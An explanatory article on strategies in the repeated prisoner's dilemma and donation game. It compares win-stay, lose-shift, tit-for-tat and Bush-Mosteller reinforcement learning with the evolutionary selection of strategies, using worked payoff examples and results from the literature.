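# Win-stay, lose-shift and reinforcement learning in repeated games, compared with the evolutionary selection of strategies

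## Repeated games, strategies and two ways behaviour can change

Someone who faces the same choice repeatedly and follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats their last action if it gave a good result and otherwise switches. Reinforcement learning models apply the same idea more gradually, making actions more likely when they have given good results. Evolutionary models of repeated games instead follow a population of players with different strategies, in which the more successful strategies become more common. Researchers use both kinds of model to explain why individuals who meet repeatedly come to cooperate or fail to, and they have tried out most of their ideas on a single game.

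### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time, and without consulting each other, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. When only one of them defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in two famous computer tournaments, and they have been standard ever since:

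| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You defect | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

Defecting pays 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other pays less than cooperating. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

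Researchers have asked what players learn since the game was first studied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium, so in early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row.

Theorists often prefer a simpler version, the donation game. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. The four payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does, whereas with Axelrod's numbers it lowers it by 2 against a cooperator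 and only 1 against a defector. So the donation game covers only some prisoner's dilemmas, but it conveniently lets one ratio, b to c, measure how much cooperation is worth. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) point out in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that the game's negative payoff makes no difference to most mathematical predictions but may well matter in the laboratory, because people are sensitive to losses.

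### What repetition makes possible

Suppose two players know that they will meet exactly ten times. Cooperating in the tenth round can't bring any later benefit, so both should defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not defect from the start. In one online experiment that Rossetti and Hilbe review, participants played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and even at the end of the 20 days cooperation stayed high until the eighth round.

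Most theoretical work avoids the problem by removing the known last round. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or two rounds when δ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. For his second tournament, Axelrod announced a stopping chance of 0.00346 per move, which gives a median length of about 200 moves. He then drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair, and they averaged 151 moves (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). The mathematics is the same if the game never ends but players value each round at only δ times the one before.

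Whether you gain by defecting in a repeated game depends on δ, the chance of another round. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever you did last. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 a round. If you always defect, you earn 2 more than that in the first round and 2 less in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so always defecting earns more only when δ is below 1/2. You could instead defect once and then go back to cooperating. That also gains 2 at once, but in the next round you cooperate while the other player retaliates, so you receive 0 instead of 3. The single defection earns more than steady cooperation when 3δ < 2, or δ < 2/3. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) restates the general result that no strategy does better than tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player once δ exceeds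 both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game both fractions reduce to c/b.

Two tit-for-tat players therefore have no reason to change if they can expect more than three rounds together. But two players who always defect have no reason to change either, however long the game, because anyone who starts cooperating alone earns 0 instead of 1. These are two of infinitely many equilibria. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) summarises the folk theorem, which holds that when δ is large enough, all payoff pairs that give both players at least P can arise in equilibrium. In equilibrium, both players may cooperate in every round, in a third of the rounds, or in none. Repetition thus makes cooperation possible without making it the predicted outcome. Which equilibrium players reach, if any, must depend on something else, and the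 natural candidate is how their behaviour changes over time.

### Strategies and the memory-one notation

A strategy in a single-round game is just a move, but in a repeated game it is a complete plan, with a first move and a response to every history that could arise. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. A plan for two rounds requires five decisions (one opening move and a reply to each of four possible outcomes), which makes 32 strategies even if players never randomise. A plan for three rounds requires 21 decisions, which makes more than two million strategies.

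An observer sees a player's moves, which show only part of the player's strategy. Two people who cooperate in every round may both be unconditional cooperators, or each may have been ready to punish the other's first defection if it had happened. Rossetti and Hilbe count this among the main difficulties in working out which strategies experimental subjects use.

Theorists usually keep the number of strategies manageable by limiting memory. A player with a memory-one strategy looks only at the last round, which had one of four outcomes: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move first. CD means the player cooperated and the other defected, which gives the player a payoff of S, while DC gives T. A vector of four numbers, the chances of cooperating after each outcome, describes the strategy. A fifth number gives the chance of cooperating in the first round, but theorists often leave it out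 because it hardly affects the average payoff in long games with occasional mistakes. The vectors below follow *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), except for grim trigger's, which comes from its definition.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect whatever happened |
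| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperate whatever happened |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x | As tit-for-tat, but overlook a defection with probability x |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good |

In the two tit-for-tat rows, the first and third numbers match, and so do the second and fourth, because these players ignore their own last move. A grim trigger player takes its own last move into account. Once it has defected, the last round can only have been DC or DD, and both entries are zero, so it keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift, in its usual form (1, 0, 0, 1), differs from grim trigger only in the fourth number.

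In theory, grim trigger is the best of these strategies at deterring defection. Axelrod notes that it can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions than any other strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a continuation probability of 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation, because a player who defects once can't restore it. Grim trigger still did badly in the tournaments. It came 7th of 14 entries in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 programs that were never first to defect. Some opponents defected occasionally to test its response and set off endless retaliation, which they had no way of predicting.

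Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. Knight and colleagues restored the surviving program code from the second and reran that tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat finished first in about 63 percent of the runs. The result is solid but depends on which other programs were entered. The average cooperation rate in that tournament was 75 percent, and many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and written programs meant to cooperate with it.

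### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Players in these models sometimes slip, intending one move but making the other. Theorists call this a "trembling hand". In errors of memory or perception, by contrast, a player makes the intended move but in response to something that did not happen. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann slips in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
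| Ann | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Ann's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 4 Ben copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Ben's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another slip can end the alternation. If the player about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the player about to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until one of them slips again.

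Over a very long game, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so the average payoff falls to (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25. Two players who tossed coins would do equally well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half, because rarer errors lengthen spells of mutual cooperation and spells of conflict in the same proportion. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The payoff falls less in a game of a few dozen rounds, because with an error rate of 1 percent per move, a pair can expect about 50 rounds before the first error.

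The tournament evidence supports this. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 percent of moves in the second tournament, the average cooperation rate dropped from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost first place. They acknowledge that the test is slightly unfair, since many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known that moves could be flipped.

Molander's remedy was a measured amount of unconditional generosity, the x in generous tit-for-tat. After each round of the alternation, exactly one player has just suffered a defection, and that player now cooperates anyway with probability x. If x is 1/3, mutual cooperation returns on average three rounds after the slip.

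More generosity would repair the damage faster, but opponents could exploit it. An opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − x, so in a long game the defection breaks even at x = 1/3. An opponent who always defects earns 5 with probability x and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff reaches the cooperative payoff of 3 only at x = 1/2. The first limit is lower, and Knight and colleagues used the same value, rounded to 0.33, for the generous tit-for-tat they entered in an enlarged tournament. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b.

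### Learning and selection

A tit-for-tat player may change moves in every round without ever changing strategy. The strategy itself can change in two quite different ways.

One way behaviour can change is through experience. Suppose a woman plays a series of repeated games, each with a new partner, and begins by always defecting. Her partners soon defect in return, and she earns little more than 1 a round. In the fifth game she tries cooperating, her partner cooperates too, and she earns 3 a round. After that she opens with cooperation more often. A single player has changed her behaviour because of what her own actions earned.

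The other way behaviour can change is through the make-up of a population. Suppose half the members of a large group play tit-for-tat and half always defect, and games last ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player earns 30 points against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a defector, an average of 19.5. A defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector, an average of 12. If members leave offspring in proportion to their points, and the offspring inherit their strategy, tit-for-tat makes up about 62 percent of the next generation, although no member has learned anything.

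Selection can also work through copying, without births or deaths. In the model Nowak studies, each player occasionally picks another at random as a role model and compares their payoffs. The better the role model has done, the more likely the player is to adopt its strategy. Although individuals change their strategies, this copying belongs with selection because they respond to someone else's success and adopt a strategy already present in the population. Axelrod makes a similar distinction between agents who update their strategies from experience and populations in which users of more successful strategies replace users of less successful ones.

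The literature sometimes describes selection in the language of learning. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, for instance, says evolutionary game theory predicts that players in a one-round donation game "learn to defect", although the process behind the prediction is selection. In experiments, subjects often play several repeated games (supergames) in a row, each with a new partner. Reacting to a partner within one supergame may only reflect a fixed strategy, whereas a change in how someone plays from one supergame to the next is evidence of learning. Win-stay, lose-shift is hard to classify because a theorist can treat it as a fixed strategy that spreads by selection or as the simplest possible way of learning from one's own payoffs.

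## The win-stay, lose-shift rule and what counts as a win

A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) compares each payoff with an aspiration level, the lowest payoff the player finds good enough. *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) defines the rule as repeating a move if and only if it earned at least that much. The player needs to know only their own last move and what it earned, whereas a tit-for-tat player must see what the other player did. Someone could follow WSLS without knowing the payoff table, or even that there was another player.

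### From the law of effect to "Pavlov"

The idea behind the rule comes from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he set out in a 1911 book, holds that animals become more likely to repeat an action followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* connects WSLS with this law. Thorndike described gradual changes in likelihood, whereas a WSLS player always switches actions after a single bad result.

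Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described the rule for a gambler who has two coins of unknown bias, may toss either one each time, and earns a dollar for every head. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Under Robbins's rule, the gambler picks the first coin at random, keeps the same coin after heads and switches coins after tails.

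If two coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the long-run share of heads under win-stay, lose-shift is (α + β − 2αβ)/(2 − α − β). Each spell with a coin ends at its first tail, so with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a spell lasts ten tosses on average with the better coin and two with the worse one. That makes an average of two tails in every twelve tosses, or 83 percent heads. Picking a coin at random and keeping it would give 70 percent on average, and always tossing the better coin would give 90 percent.

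Robbins measured the rule by how much the gambler loses by not knowing which coin is better. The loss is at most 17.2 cents a toss, reached when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.586. For a gambler who ignores the results, the loss can reach 50 cents. But the WSLS gambler's loss never shrinks, because they forget everything except the last toss. Robbins showed that a gambler with a longer memory can bring the average loss down to zero. This gambler tosses whichever coin has the better record so far, except on some prearranged, increasingly rare tosses that go to each coin regardless of its record.

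Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* that a gambler who chooses between two coins, and wants as many successes as possible from a fixed number of tosses, should always stay with a coin that has just won if their initial beliefs about the two coins are independent. The lose-shift half of the rule has no such justification, because a coin that has landed heads 90 times in 100 is still a good bet after one tail.

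Unlike a coin, the other player in a repeated game may react to what you do. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described the rule's use in the prisoner's dilemma in their 1965 book on the game, and called a player who follows it a simpleton. David and Vivian Kraines were using the name Pavlov by 1989. Their *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (1993) studies a family of Pavlovian strategies, whose users respond to reward and punishment as a conditioned animal would. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund then made the name famous with *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which reported the rule's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

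Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, argues that the rule should have been called "Skinner" rather than "Pavlov". Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food was coming, whatever they did. B. F. Skinner studied how animals change their behaviour according to its consequences, which is much closer to win-stay, lose-shift.

### What the aspiration level decides

WSLS specifies a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma only once the aspiration level is set. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a level of 2 lies between P and R. A player with this level repeats their move after mutual cooperation (payoff 3) or after defecting on a cooperator (5). They switch to defection after cooperating with a defector (0) and to cooperation after mutual defection (1). Their probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are therefore (1, 0, 0, 1).

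Other aspiration levels produce other strategies. In *Evolution of Cooperation Facilitated by Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Aspiration Levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2011) distinguish five ranges of aspiration level and match them to strategies that Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy analysed in 1995. The last column gives the average payoff when two players of the same type play a very long game with rare mistakes.

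| Aspiration level | Payoffs that count as wins | Chances of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below S | T, R, P, S | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.25 |
| Between S and P | T, R, P | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Between P and R | T, R | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Between R and T | T | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Above T | None | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2.25 |

Players with a level below S are satisfied with any payoff, so they repeat their first move, whether cooperation or defection, until a slip changes it. Raising the level above S produces the memory-one form of grim trigger. These players switch from cooperation to defection when someone exploits them, but mutual defection satisfies them, so they stay there. If two of them start out cooperating, one slip is enough to leave both defecting.

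Asking for more than R doesn't help either. Players with a level between R and T cooperate only after mutual defection, because they count both R (3) and P (1) as losses. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 2 per round. Players with a level above T change their move every round. Only a level between P and R lets two players of the same type keep cooperating.

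A small difference in what satisfies people could therefore make them appear to use quite different strategies. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Someone who is content as long as they don't lose money has an aspiration level of 0. They count mutual defection, which pays 0, as a win, so they play (1, 0, 0, 0). Someone who wants to gain at least 1 counts it as a loss and plays (1, 0, 0, 1).

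No fixed aspiration level produces tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player keeps cooperating after earning R = 3 from mutual cooperation, but switches back to cooperation after earning T = 5 by defecting on a cooperator. No single threshold can make 3 a win and 5 a loss. Because T is larger than R, anyone who applies a fixed threshold and stays with cooperation after CC must also stay with defection after DC. If such a player gives up defection after DD, they must also give up cooperation after CD, because S is smaller than P. An experimenter can check both predictions without knowing a subject's aspiration level.

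The aspiration level may also change during play. Tanabe and Masuda let it drift towards the payoffs a player has recently received. In Posch's *Win Stay—Lose Shift* (1997), players can average their payoffs over several rounds before comparing the average with the level, so one bad round need not make them switch.

*Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) defines a win by comparing a player's payoff with someone else's. Players in a large population meet a new partner every round and switch moves if their last payoff was lower than another player's. If they compare themselves with the partner they are about to play, the whole population ends up cooperating. Pairs in which only one player cooperates gradually disappear, which leaves players who have just earned R (for mutual cooperation) or P (for mutual defection). When one of each meets, the player who earned P switches to cooperation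 and the other keeps cooperating. If players instead compare themselves with a random player and then play someone else, everyone ends up defecting.

The cooperative result depends on partners changing. If two players stayed together and compared payoffs with each other, they would be equal after CC and after DD, so neither would switch. After a one-sided defection, only the cooperator would be worse off and switch. This is (1, 0, 0, 0) again, and a pair in mutual defection would keep defecting. Posch and his co-authors had earlier studied players whose aspiration levels adapt through learning or selection. They concluded that, in many kinds of two-player game, rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough to produce an efficient outcome.

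### Playing against itself and against other strategies

From here on, WSLS means the usual version, (1, 0, 0, 1). Suppose Ann and Ben both use it and Ann slips in round 3, as she did when they played tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | D (slip) | D | C | C |
| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Ann's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

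Ann's slip earns her 5, so she defects again. Ben earns 0, so he switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip. Tit-for-tat players would still be taking turns defecting.

The recovery works because a player using (1, 0, 0, 1) cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After any round, Ann and Ben agree on whether their moves matched, so they make the same move next. They then both cooperate in the following round because their moves matched. If one of them slips again in round 4, the recovery starts over.

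Mistakes therefore cost two WSLS players little. According to the formulas in Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, each of them averages about 3 − 5ε in a very long game, where ε is a small chance of slipping on any move. With a 1 percent error rate that is 2.95, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. The same formulas give the average payoffs against other strategies when slips are very rare:

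| Opponent | WSLS player's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The WSLS player averages 4 against an unconditional cooperator because of mistakes. The two cooperate until one defects by mistake. If the WSLS player does, it earns 5 and repeats the move. If the cooperator does, the WSLS player gets 0, switches to defection, and earns 5 in the next round. In both cases, the WSLS player keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Over a long game, it earns R in half the rounds and T in the other half. Nowak and Sigmund counted this exploitation among the rule's main advantages because it keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading in a population of WSLS players, where they would make it easy for defectors to invade.

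Against an opponent who always defects, a WSLS player switches between cooperating and defecting every round. Cooperating earns S = 0, which is below the aspiration level, so the player defects next. Defecting earns P = 1, which is also below the aspiration level, so the player cooperates again. A tit-for-tat player would earn 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that.

Whether a WSLS player can recover from a mistake also depends on the partner. If a WSLS player and a tit-for-tat player are cooperating and the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the WSLS player defects in the next round while the tit-for-tat player copies the earlier cooperation. Both defect in the round after that, because the WSLS player has just earned 5 and the tit-for-tat player copies the defection. The WSLS player then switches to cooperation while the tit-for-tat player defects, repeating the moves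 from the round of the mistake. This three-round cycle gives each player an average payoff of 2 per round, and only another mistake can end it.

### When defecting against WSLS pays

Two WSLS players who make no mistakes earn R a round. Someone who always defects against a WSLS player earns T and P in turn, an average of (T + P)/2. So the defector does worse than the WSLS players do with each other only if

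2R > T + P.

In the donation game this becomes 2(b − c) > b, or b > 2c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, but WSLS players earn more with each other than a defector earns against them only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, they earn 2 a round and the defector averages 1.5.

With Axelrod's payoffs, 2R and T + P both equal 6, so a defector earns as much against a WSLS player as WSLS players earn with each other. Mistakes give the defector an advantage. In the formulas of Imhof and colleagues, a defector who makes mistakes at the same rate ε as everyone else earns about 3 − 1.5ε against a WSLS player, while WSLS players earn 3 − 5ε with each other.

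A slightly less forgiving player can reverse this. Brembs reports that a player with the chances (0.999, 0.001, 0.001, 0.995) resists unconditional defectors. The important change is the last number, which means that this player occasionally fails to return to cooperation after mutual defection, so the defector gets T a little less often. If the defector also cooperates by accident once in a thousand moves, it averages about 2.9945, while two of these modified WSLS players average about 2.9950 against each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a conclusion about how WSLS fares against defectors can depend on details this small.

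A single deliberate defection leads to the same comparison. Ann's slip earned her 5 and then 1, a total of 6, and she would have earned the same 6 by cooperating twice. Ben, who did nothing wrong, got 1 instead of 6. If the game might end after any round, Ann has a reason to defect, because she collects the 5 at once while the round of punishment may never come. With continuation probability δ, she gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round with probability δ. Defecting once doesn't pay if

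δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side is 1, so any chance that the game will end makes the defection profitable. In the donation game it is c/(b − c), or 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. Tit-for-tat needs only c/b, or 1/3, to deter defection in that game. WSLS players need a longer expected game because they forgive after one round.

When δ is high enough, neither of two WSLS players can gain by departing from the rule after any history, including one that contains mistakes. This makes the pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of tit-for-tat strategies usually isn't one, because after a mistake the players take turns defecting, which lowers their payoffs, and one of them would do better to end the alternation. Imhof and colleagues say this is why some authors call WSLS "perfect tit-for-tat".

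### Three meanings of the name

Researchers use the name WSLS for a fixed strategy, for a way of learning which move to make, and for a way of deciding when to change strategy.

Imhof and colleagues treat win-stay, lose-shift as a fixed strategy. Their players are born with the numbers (1, 0, 0, 1) and keep them for life, while the count of such players in the population changes. Tanabe and Masuda call players with a fixed aspiration level "nonlearning" for a similar reason, and reserve the word "learning" for changes in that level.

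For Robbins's gambler, by contrast, WSLS is a way of learning, because the results so far determine which coin to toss next. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) applies a relative of the rule to games in which two people must agree on what initially meaningless signals mean. Its players have some inertia, so they don't always switch after a failure. They establish conventions much faster than simple reinforcement learners do, and more reliably reach the best ones. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* shows that such learning is closely related to graded models. In its task, people predict which of two outcomes will come next, and a reinforcement learner that never explores and counts only the latest outcome becomes a strict WSLS player.

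A WSLS player does not accumulate experience. After a thousand rounds against an unconditional defector, it still cooperates every second round. A player that learned from all its past rounds would presumably have stopped cooperating long before.

A player can also apply WSLS to whole strategies. Suppose a man plays a series of ten-round games, each with a new partner, and wants at least 20 points from each. In one game he defects every round and earns 14 points, so he switches to tit-for-tat for the next. He earns 30 points in that game and keeps tit-for-tat. He is following WSLS between games, but within each game he copies his partner's last move. After defecting against a cooperator he returns to cooperation, whereas a player who applied WSLS to single moves would defect again. An experimenter who looked only at moves would classify him as a tit-for-tat player.

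A player who abandons a strategy must also choose what to replace it with. Posch compares players who switch to the other move after doing worse than someone else with players who copy that person's move. Copying requires knowing how another player behaved, while a plain WSLS player needs to know only their own payoff.

### Alternating moves and games with three actions

The two-round recovery depends on both players moving at the same time. Imhof and colleagues point out that WSLS players don't correct mistakes when they take turns. Suppose Ann and Ben alternate, and each cooperates if their own last move matched the other's latest one. If Ann defects by mistake, they don't return to steady cooperation.

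| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben | Ann |
| Move | C | C | D (slip) | D | C | D | D | C | D |

Ben answers Ann's slip with a defection. Ann sees two defections and cooperates. Ben then compares her cooperation with his own earlier defection, and since the moves don't match, he defects again. From then on only one move in three is cooperative, and the pair can escape only if one of them slips again at the right moment. Unlike in the simultaneous game, Ann and Ben never judge the same pair of moves. Imhof and colleagues add that strategies with a longer memory can use the idea behind WSLS and still correct mistakes in the alternating game.

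With three actions, the rule is incomplete because it doesn't specify which action to shift to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons cooperation can only defect. A rock-paper-scissors player who loses with rock could shift to paper, which copies the opponent's winning move, to scissors, which would have beaten it, or to one of the two at random. All three responses count as lose-shift, but they lead to different predictions.

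Draws also complicate what counts as a win. If a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, players with an aspiration level just above 0 shift after a draw, and players with a level just below 0 stay. The benchmark for detecting the rule also depends on the number of actions. Someone choosing at random shifts half the time with two actions and two thirds of the time with three, and *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* uses the two-thirds benchmark. In a three-action game, a subject who shifts after 66 percent of losses may look like a lose-shift player but be choosing at random.

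## Reinforcement learning models driven by one's own payoffs

Reinforcement learners choose each action with some probability and adjust these probabilities as payoffs come in. Unlike players who follow win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), they can let a long run of good results outweigh a single bad one.

### The Bush-Mosteller model

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published one of the first models of this kind in 1955. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, study a version that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied to the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. Each player cooperates with some probability and otherwise defects. After each round, the player compares the payoff with an aspiration level A and calculates a stimulus s:

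s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A).

The stimulus lies between −1 and 1. It is positive after a win and negative after a loss. The player then changes the probability p of the action just taken:

- after a win, the new p is p + l·s·(1 − p)
- after a loss, the new p is p + l·s·p

The learning rate l lies between 0 and 1. A win raises p by part of the gap between p and 1, while a loss lowers p by part of its current value. The two actions' probabilities add up to 1, so the other action's probability changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

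With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, the largest possible distance is 3. The table shows what happens with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Last round | Payoff | Stimulus | New chance of cooperating, if it was 0.5 | New chance of cooperating, if it was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.917 |
| CD | 0 | −2/3 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| DC | 5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
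| DD | 1 | −1/3 | 0.583 | 0.917 |

Mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.583, a sixth of the way to 1. Cooperating with a defector lowers it from 0.5 by a third, to 0.333. Mutual defection raises it by the same amount as mutual cooperation, because payoffs of 1 and 3 are equally far from 2.

Players need to know only their own moves and payoffs, and enough about the range of payoffs to calculate the stimulus. The change in a move's probability after each round depends on its current value and the latest payoff, so learning doesn't slow down with experience. If the aspiration level is so low that every payoff counts as a win, the model becomes Cross's rule, which is closely related to a standard equation for evolutionary selection.

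### Win-stay, lose-shift as a limiting case

Suppose a player has a learning rate of 1 and counts every win as a stimulus of 1 and every loss as −1. A win then raises the probability of the last action to 1, and a loss lowers it to 0, whatever it was before. This player follows WSLS, which is the strategy (1, 0, 0, 1) when the aspiration level is 2.

A learning rate of 1 isn't enough by itself to produce win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), because WSLS players ignore how large a win or loss was. If the stimulus still depends on the size of the payoff, a player who was certain to defect and earned 1 from mutual defection will defect again with probability 2/3.

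Gradual learners' longer memory makes it harder for them to recover from a mistake. When Ann slipped in a game between two WSLS players, both she and Ben defected in the next round and then returned to cooperation. Suppose instead they are Bush-Mosteller learners with a learning rate of 0.5 who have come to cooperate almost every time. Ann's slip earns her 5 and cuts her chance of cooperating to about 0.5. Ben earns 0, which cuts his to about 0.67. In the next round, they make the same move only half the time; otherwise, one exploits the other again.

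### How two learners fall into cooperation

Macy and Flache studied what happens when two such learners play each other for a long time. With the values in the table, their chances of cooperating tend to settle around 1/3. At that point, both cooperate in a ninth of rounds and both defect in four ninths. Either outcome raises a player's chance of cooperating by 1/9. The player is exploited in two ninths of rounds, which lowers the chance by 1/9, and exploits the other in another two ninths, which lowers it by 1/6. These changes average to zero. If the chances drift away from 1/3, the average change moves them back toward it, so Macy and Flache called this point a self-correcting equilibrium.

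Two players who are certain to cooperate also have no reason to change, because each earns 3 every round and counts it as a win. Macy and Flache called this a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Players can reach it from the self-correcting equilibrium only by luck, which Macy and Flache called stochastic collusion. Whenever both make the same move, each player's chance of defecting shrinks by a sixth. If each starts with a 1/3 chance of cooperating, 11 such rounds in a row raise both chances above 0.9. The probability of such a run is only about 1 in 190, but a pair that keeps playing gets many attempts.

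Cooperation is still fragile when each player cooperates with probability 0.9. In most rounds both cooperate, which raises each player's probability slightly, to 0.917. But in 18 percent of rounds just one player defects, and then the defector's probability of cooperating drops to 0.45 and the other player's to 0.6. These drops are large enough to make the average change negative.

The pair can nevertheless go on cooperating forever, because each round of mutual cooperation makes the next defection less likely. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who each start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating have about a 44 percent chance of never defecting, given a learning rate of 0.5, an aspiration level of 2 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each. With Axelrod's payoffs, the chance is about 29 percent.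 A pair that stops cooperating can start again, so without mistakes it approaches permanent cooperation with probability 1.

How long players take to settle into cooperation depends heavily on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, starting each player with a 0.5 chance of cooperating. With a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, most players still had a chance of cooperating near 0.37, the self-correcting equilibrium for those payoffs, after more than two million rounds. Slow learners take smaller steps, so they need a much longer run of luck. With Axelrod's payoffs, the direct climb from 1/3 to 0.9 takes them 91 matching rounds instead of 11. Knowing that slow learners will eventually cooperate is therefore almost no help in predicting what they will do in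 an experiment lasting a few hundred rounds.

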